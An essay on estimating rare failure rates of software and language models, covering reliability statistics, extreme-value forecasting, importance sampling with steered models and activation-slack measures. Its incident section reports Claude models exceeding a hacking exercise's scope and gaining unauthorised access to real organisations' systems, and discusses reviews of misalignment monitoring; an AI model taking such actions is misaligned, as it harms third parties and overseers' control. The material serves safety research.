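Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to run a flight-control program to measure its reliability. They considered a requirement that the probability of failure be at most one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, the program can fail on at most about 3 inputs in a quadrillion ($10^{15}$). A program that just meets this standard runs for 1.1 million years on average before it fails. With 10,000 copies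 running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

Testing takes much less time if a system receives few inputs in use and testers can run it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day in use and ten inputs a second in testing. Language models are faster to test than flight controls because a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel without waiting for real events. The advantage is smaller for agents, because a single test may take hours.

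Fixing each failure as it appears has diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

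A fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long period without failures. This may be a bigger problem in neural networks, because further training to remove one failure changes weights that many features share, which changes the interference on inputs unrelated to that failure. Strictly speaking, the earlier clean tests were run on a different network.

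Adding a second system to check the first doesn't remove the need for large tests. Suppose that, in separate tests, a model gives an unsafe reply to one query in 1,000 and a monitor misses one unsafe reply in 1,000. If the errors are independent, one query in a million leads to an undetected unsafe reply. If the monitor fails on the same inputs as the model, the rate is one in 1,000. Separate tests can't distinguish these cases, so the developer has to test the two systems together. By the rule of three, showing that the combined rate is below one in a million takes 3 million queries with no undetected unsafe replies.

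Separately written versions of a conventional program may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini discuss one explanation, that some inputs are harder than others for every version, however separately the programmers worked. For language models, Gong and colleagues found interference patterns shared by two small models, which also suggests that failures may not be independent.

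### What does a clean record predict?

The rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate, but a developer may want to know how likely the next failure is. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. They first assume complete ignorance, represented here by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After $n$ clean tests, a rate $p$ has a weight proportional to $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. The chance that the next $N$ queries are also free of failures is then the average of $e^{-Np}$ over those weights:

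$$\int_0^\infty n e^{-np}\, e^{-Np}\, dp = \frac{n}{n+N}$$

When $N = n$, the result is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. A model that has passed 30 million tests with no failures has a 3% chance of getting through a billion queries without one.

Stronger prior beliefs make the prediction more favorable. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a prior belief counts as $b$ additional clean tests, and the chance of a first day without failures becomes $(b+n)/(b+n+N)$. For that chance to be even, a model with 30 million clean tests needs a $b$ of 970 million, so 97% of the evidence is what the developer believed before running any tests. Littlewood and Strigini accept such beliefs in principle but insist that they need a scientific foundation.

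One possible foundation is a good record with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ previous projects, and there is no other information, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next product falls short is still about 8%. Even this estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software.

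Another approach is to ask an expert for a single claim they are fairly confident about, instead of a complete prior belief. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) do this in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, and look for conclusions that err on the side of caution.

Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a model never fails in a certain way, and assumes nothing about the failure rate if it can. After 30 million clean tests, the chance of at least one such failure in the next billion queries is at most about 9%, compared with 97% under complete ignorance. Almost all of this improvement comes from the expert's initial confidence, which already limited the chance to 10% before any tests. The tests barely lower that limit because they can't rule out a failure rate of, say, 1 in 250 million. At that rate, 30 million tests would probably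 find no failures, while a billion queries would produce about four.

A mathematical proof could support this kind of claim about interference, but guarantees such as Hänni and colleagues' cover only networks built to a particular design. No comparable guarantee exists for a trained language model. Methods that use near-failures or deliberately sample risky inputs may provide some of the missing evidence.

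Engineers in other fields have partly avoided the problem by requiring less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear power guideline that never lets designers assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Ordinary testing can establish that rate with 30,000 clean tests. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. A company that uses a language model as an agent could require a person's approval before the agent deletes data or transfers money.

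### A low failure rate can still mean high expected harm

The rule of three limits how often failures happen but not how bad they are. If the bound on the failure rate holds and no failure can do more harm than $H$, the expected harm per query is at most

$$\frac{3H}{n}$$

so without a limit on $H$ there is no limit on the expected harm.

Two hypothetical models each fail on 1 in 10 million queries, or 100 times a day at a billion queries a day. Every failure of the first model costs $100, so its failures cost $10,000 a day. The second is the same, except that one failure in 1,000 costs $1 billion. Such a failure happens about once in ten days, so the average cost is about $100 million a day. Both models have a 5% chance of passing 30 million tests without a failure. Even if testers saw a few hundred of the second model's failures, they would probably see only $100 ones and underestimate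 the average, as happened with the error counts in Li and colleagues' simulations.

Failures of a widely used model can also coincide. Every copy has the same weights, so an input that triggers an interference error in one copy triggers it in all of them. If thousands of companies send the model that input, for example in a standard form or a popular news article, they may all get the same bad result within hours. Even if the average failure rate per query is no higher, a thousand simultaneous failures may be much harder to repair than a thousand spread over a year.

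### How AI companies report rare misbehaviour

Companies' published figures on serious misbehaviour often come from special tests or searches rather than random samples of use. The examples below, in which models took actions they should not have taken, show how developers currently count rare failures, but they are not evidence of interference.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The model had internet access and lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its general-release models, so this rate is not an estimate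 for ordinary users. Even 43 runs without a failure would have been compatible with a failure rate of almost 7%.

Much larger counts have a different weakness because they can miss failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude models could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had left out some transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further incidents of similar severity.

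Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower. The larger search covered many kinds of transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible, so the lower rate does not mean the models were safer. The initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it could have missed other kinds of misbehaviour.

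Anthropic mainly describes the most serious risks in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely". It calls the expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts "low", but lists as a limitation that such misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than expected. One of its arguments is that earlier Anthropic models were not severely misaligned. Littlewood and Strigini derived their formula about past products for this kind of evidence. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. Words like these can express a judgement that no test could measure, but nobody can convert them into a number of failures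 per day.

Interference may also fall between the categories. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz explains that context-dependent misalignment occurs under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss, and doubts that it is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment. A rare interference error would fit those conditions. But he notes that the threat model covers intentional harm and excludes "honest mistakes". An unsafe output caused by an accidental overlap of features would probably count as a mistake, however serious its effects.

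METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, describing this as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on evidence that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

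The doubt about detection matters for any clean record, because a reassuring result is weak evidence of low risk if the method would probably give the same result at a higher risk. In the same way, 1,000 clean tests are weak evidence against a failure rate of 1 in a million. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

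## Can other methods see further into the tail than counting failures?

In experiments, some methods have measured failure rates hundreds of times lower than ordinary testing could with the same number of tests. They record more about each test than whether it failed, or they make failures more common and correct for this afterwards. Each method relies on an assumption about the unobserved part of the tail, and a rare interference failure could violate that assumption.

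### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

If the software draws tokens at random, a query that received a safe reply may still have had some chance of a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for every query in a test and use the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

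The method first converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of very large or small observations, gives three possible shapes for the tail. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

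when $\psi$ is large, with $a$ negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among $n$ queries, the highest score should be roughly where $S(\psi) = 1/n$. Solving for $\psi$ and converting back to a probability gives the predicted risk of the worst query, $p_n$:

$$-\log p_n = e^{b/a}\, n^{-1/|a|}$$

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-5}$. Then $-\log_{10} p_n$ has fallen from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. It should fall to about 4.2 for 10,000 queries and 3.5 for 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 3,000.

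Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using a language model to write 100,000 queries for each. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute from the token probabilities without sampling. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

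The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when using 900 queries to predict 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If 72% of predictions were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

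Predictions were better in two more realistic tests. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for a product, followed by multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The predicted probability of the worst answer was off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no tested prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer would need a prediction.

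The main assumption is that the line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to ten points is sensitive to chance, and that the test set may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures* (2026), a forum post on a related method, suggests that the regular pattern may come more from how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset than from the model's outputs. A different set of prompts could then have a different tail.

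### Sampling from a less safe copy

Measuring a small elicitation probability by sampling takes many replies. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing replies from a different model that gives harmful ones more often. For a fixed query, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives reply $y$, let $q(y)$ be the probability that the less safe model gives it, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. Then

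$$\sum_y p(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)$$

The left side is the original model's rate of harmful replies. The right side is an average over replies from the less safe model, with each harmful reply weighted by $p(y)/q(y)$. The tester can therefore estimate the original rate by sampling from the less safe model and applying these weights.

Suppose the original model gives harmful reply A with probability 0.00002 and harmful reply B with probability 0.00008, so its total rate is 1 in 10,000. The less safe model gives A 10% of the time and B 40%. Both replies then have a weight of 0.0002. Among 500 samples from the less safe model, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is

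$$\frac{250 \times 0.0002}{500} = 0.0001$$

with a standard error of about 4.5%. Direct sampling would need 5 million replies for the same precision, and 500 direct samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time.

The estimate can also go badly wrong. Suppose the less safe model gives A 50% of the time, but B only once in a million. The estimate is still correct on average, because B would have a weight of 80 if it appeared. But 500 samples will almost certainly contain no B, and the estimate will then be about 0.00002, five times too low. Nothing in the samples reveals the problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage.

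In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the less safe model by steering, or adding a vector to the original model's activations. For harmful requests, they push the activations along the refusal direction towards compliance. A stronger push produces more harmful replies, but those replies resemble the original model's less. The researchers therefore mix the two models' token probabilities, or return to the original model after a certain number of tokens, and search for the settings that should give the most stable estimate.

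They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five chat models, using 10,000 direct samples per request for comparison. Importance sampling reached similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless questions. The reduction is far smaller than in the example with two replies because the weight of a long reply is a product over all its tokens. If the probabilities the two models give each token differ by 5% over 100 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 130.

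Direct sampling shows that testing one reply per request can miss rare harmful replies. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When it drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one that an automated judge labeled harmful. But the 74% figure depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 on average would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if every reply were safe.

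### How far can output sampling reach?

Newer methods have estimated much lower probabilities. Yang and colleagues change the model's weights instead of its activations, by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. A penalty keeps the copy from straying too far from the original, and they relax or tighten it depending on how unevenly the samples are weighted in the estimate. They tested the method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. When the event was the appearance of particular tokens and its probability was below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. These events were simple enough for the researchers to establish the true probability independently, which would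 be much harder for a harmful reply.

Other methods keep the original model and change how they explore its replies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that shifts computing effort toward partly written replies that look likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that repeatedly alters complete replies and uses a score to decide which changes to keep. When Yang and colleagues tried this second approach on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

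All these methods hold the prompt fixed and vary only the output. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious limit for studying interference. They had another language model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around refusals. Some rewrites changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The lower estimate is uncertain, because 10,000 direct samples were too few to check it. The 28% estimate is easy to check, but a tester who used only the original wording would have missed it.

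Interference could cause such jumps, since a rewrite changes which features are active. A small difference in meaning could also cause them, and so could training that covered one wording better than the other. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Angell and colleagues then combined their estimates with extreme-value theory to predict the worst risk among unseen queries. This worked well, but the unseen set was only a little more than twice as large as the test set. Most of the original requests also probably had versions in both sets, because the researchers split the rewrites at random. This was a much easier test than predicting failures among a billion new queries.

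### Estimating how often rare inputs cause failures

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied the opposite case, in which the input varies and determines the output. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers that always produced the most probable token. They drew random inputs from several known distributions and estimated how often the model would output a given token. This setting is closer to interference, which is also fixed for a given input.

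Wu and Hilton established the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The methods they compared could use only 65,536 runs, so even an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear less than once on average.

One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the target token and applies importance sampling to them. The search changes an input token by token to raise the target's score. Because it finds such inputs more often than they occur in the original distribution, importance sampling weights the results to correct for the difference. Computing these weights requires a formula for the probability of each input.

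Another approach models the activations instead. Quadratic logit decomposition takes the final activations from ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and the other containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. It assumes that the two parts are independent, so that parts from different inputs can be combined.

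Wu and Hilton found that both groups of methods did better than direct sampling and that input search was the more accurate. But they also give an example where search is hopeless. Suppose a model fails only when a cryptographic function of the input, such as SHA-256, has a particular value. Nobody knows how to find such inputs, but their frequency is easy to estimate by treating the function's output as random. A method that models the distribution can therefore give a useful answer without finding any failures.

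Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and data but judged input search less favourably. The earlier comparison had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know. Without this adjustment, input search often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

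Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It scores each activation by the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor, and the target wins when the gap reaches zero. If one activation in ten passes a first level of this score, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for six levels, the final probability is one in a million. At each level, the method discards the lowest-scoring activations, copies the others and moves the copies at random to spread them out, without letting them fall below the level.

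This method had less bias than quadratic logit decomposition, but its errors varied more from one token to another. When the researchers penalised underestimates much more than overestimates, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its estimates were usually too high. A safety tester might prefer overestimates. Parulekar and Liu's method also starts from an approximate model of the activations, in which each coordinate varies independently. They traced some of the method's worst underestimates to the wrong shape of this model's tail.

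### Calculating a rare probability without running the network

ARC has since tried to do without samples altogether. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it aimed to predict a network's output better than random sampling does. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues achieved this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) for networks that have random weights and consist only of layers of neurons.

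Their method describes the distribution of activations at each layer by its cumulants. The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance. The rest are all zero for a bell curve and measure how far the distribution departs from one. The method starts with the known cumulants of the input, works out how each layer changes them, and derives the output probability from the result.

The researchers tested the calculation on rare events by estimating how often a final value would exceed 3 in networks with a width of 256. With the computation of 5,695 ordinary runs, direct sampling is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower than that, the calculation's relative error was below 30%. It remained better than every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower.

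The method becomes less accurate with depth. At this width, its best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling at estimating average outputs in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient in networks with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Training is a bigger obstacle. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that specific departures from the bell curve can matter much more in a trained network, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to follow. ARC writes that matching random sampling on a model with just 432 weights from *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained models, would be a major breakthrough.

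*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by an ARC researcher, describes the longer-term plan. ARC would watch a network during training, record the structure it acquires, and use that record to better estimate how often the network will fail catastrophically. According to the overview, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate, and has spent little time on inputs as varied as real users' queries.

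Interference might suit this approach better than other causes of failure, because the calculation starts from a bell curve and a sum of many small, unrelated errors is close to one. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part. Much of the interference might belong to the random part, but nobody has tested this.

### Measuring how close an input came to failing

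If researchers know which internal decision could fail, they can measure how much of its margin remains on each input. Li and colleagues call the smallest remaining margin in a layer its slack. In the earlier example, a layer of width 27,500 computes the AND of every pair of features. The two largest errors on a typical input add up to 0.44 and the margin is 0.5, so the slack is 0.06.

The slack can be found without checking all 500 billion gates, because the worst gate always combines extreme reads. It is enough to know the two largest and two smallest reads among the active features, and the same among the inactive ones. If the slack is positive, every output is correct and stays correct as long as each read changes by less than half the slack, or 0.03 in the example.

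A test that records slack provides a number even if nothing fails. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 inputs through such a layer and finds:

| Slack below | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% |

Inputs become ten times rarer with each further drop of 0.05 in slack. If this continues, the slack falls below 0 on 1 input in 10,000. The rule of three would only show that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000.

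Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such a pattern. Near the width at which the layer becomes reliable, the slack depends on the largest active and inactive reads, whose distributions approach the Gumbel form. In the tail of a Gumbel distribution, each step of equal size makes an input rarer by about the same factor. The researchers therefore propose fitting a Gumbel curve to the observed slacks and extending it to zero slack.

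For the simulated layers, the extrapolation should overestimate the chance of errors, because the tail of a bell curve falls faster than the Gumbel form predicts. In the simulations with 1.1 trillion features, the Gumbel formula gave a width of about 420,000 for 99% of trials to be free of errors, but 99.8% were already error-free at 410,000. This margin depends on the simulation's random feature directions, and a trained network could have a heavier tail.

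Before anyone could use this on a language model, researchers would have to identify the features that a decision reads, the direction in which it reads each one and the threshold it applies. They would also have to know which decisions affect safety, because a layer might have very little slack in decisions that no later layer uses. The formula also covers only one layer, and its shortcut through extreme reads works only if every gate combines its features in the same way. Li and colleagues propose starting with small trained networks whose features are known and checking whether the extreme reads predict exactly which inputs fail.

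Simpler measures are available now, such as the gap between the scores of the two most probable tokens or the distance to the edge of an activation plateau. Neither is a reliable substitute, because both can be large even after interference has flipped an earlier decision.

### A failure that leaves the observed tail smooth

Extrapolation can fail completely if the rare failures have a different cause from the near-failures. Suppose a network has much more room than in the last example: 10% of ordinary inputs have a slack below 0.55, and every further drop of 0.05 makes an input ten times rarer. The slack of ordinary inputs then reaches zero only once in $10^{12}$ inputs. But one input in 100 million contains an unusual combination of features that flips the decision outright. If $w$ is the share of such inputs, the failure rate is

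$$(1 - w) \times 10^{-12} + w \times 1 \approx 10^{-8} \qquad \text{with } w = 10^{-8}$$

A million random tests have only a 1% chance of including one of these inputs. In the other 99% of cases, the tester sees a regular tail, with a lowest slack of about 0.3, and extrapolates to a failure rate of 1 in $10^{12}$, which is 10,000 times too low. For a service with a billion queries a day, the tester would expect one failure in about three years, but there would be ten a day. A better fit to the same data wouldn't help, because the data contain no trace of the second cause.

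Interference could plausibly behave like this if a rare input set off a seizure like those in the rotation experiment, where idle circuits switched on and spread noise. A tester who measured only the error in the active circuits would see a regular pattern across ordinary inputs, with no sign of the seizure. Measuring how close the idle circuits came to switching on might give a warning instead.

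### Which methods could detect interference?

| Method | What varies | How it could miss an interference failure |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation forecasting | Queries and replies | The risk jumps on a rare query instead of rising gradually |
| Sampling from a steered model | Replies only | None of the chosen prompts triggers the error |
| Input search | Inputs only | The search doesn't reach the harmful combination |
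| Activation modelling | Inputs only | The model of ordinary activations has the wrong tail |
| Slack | Inputs only | The tester measures the wrong decision |

Error correction is a particular problem for elicitation forecasting. Suppose a model's chance of complying with a request depends smoothly on an internal score, and interference shifts this score a little. The elicitation probability might then rise from 0.7% to 4.7%, and the forecast would reflect the near-failure. But if an earlier layer rounds the value to 0 or 1, the elicitation probability stays at 0.7% until interference pushes the value past the rounding threshold, and then it jumps. Slack measured before the rounding would still show how close the value came to the threshold.

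Sampling from a steered model can measure the effect of interference on a given prompt very accurately. Steering changes the activations, and therefore the interference, but this does not bias the estimate, because the importance weights compare only the probabilities of the finished text. However, the samples can miss some kinds of harmful reply. Steering along the refusal direction makes the model willing to help. If an interference error leads to a different sort of harmful reply, such as a wrong dose in otherwise ordinary medical advice, the steered model may hardly ever produce it.

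Input search is the only one of these methods that looks for damaging combinations, so it has the best chance of finding the second cause in the mixture example. Stevinson and colleagues showed, by attacking small networks, that such searches can exploit interference. To calculate a failure rate from a damaging input, the tester must also know how likely that input is in ordinary use. Wu and Hilton had a formula for this because they chose the input distributions themselves. No such formula exists for real users' queries, so a search can prove that a failure is possible but not how often, if ever, it will happen.
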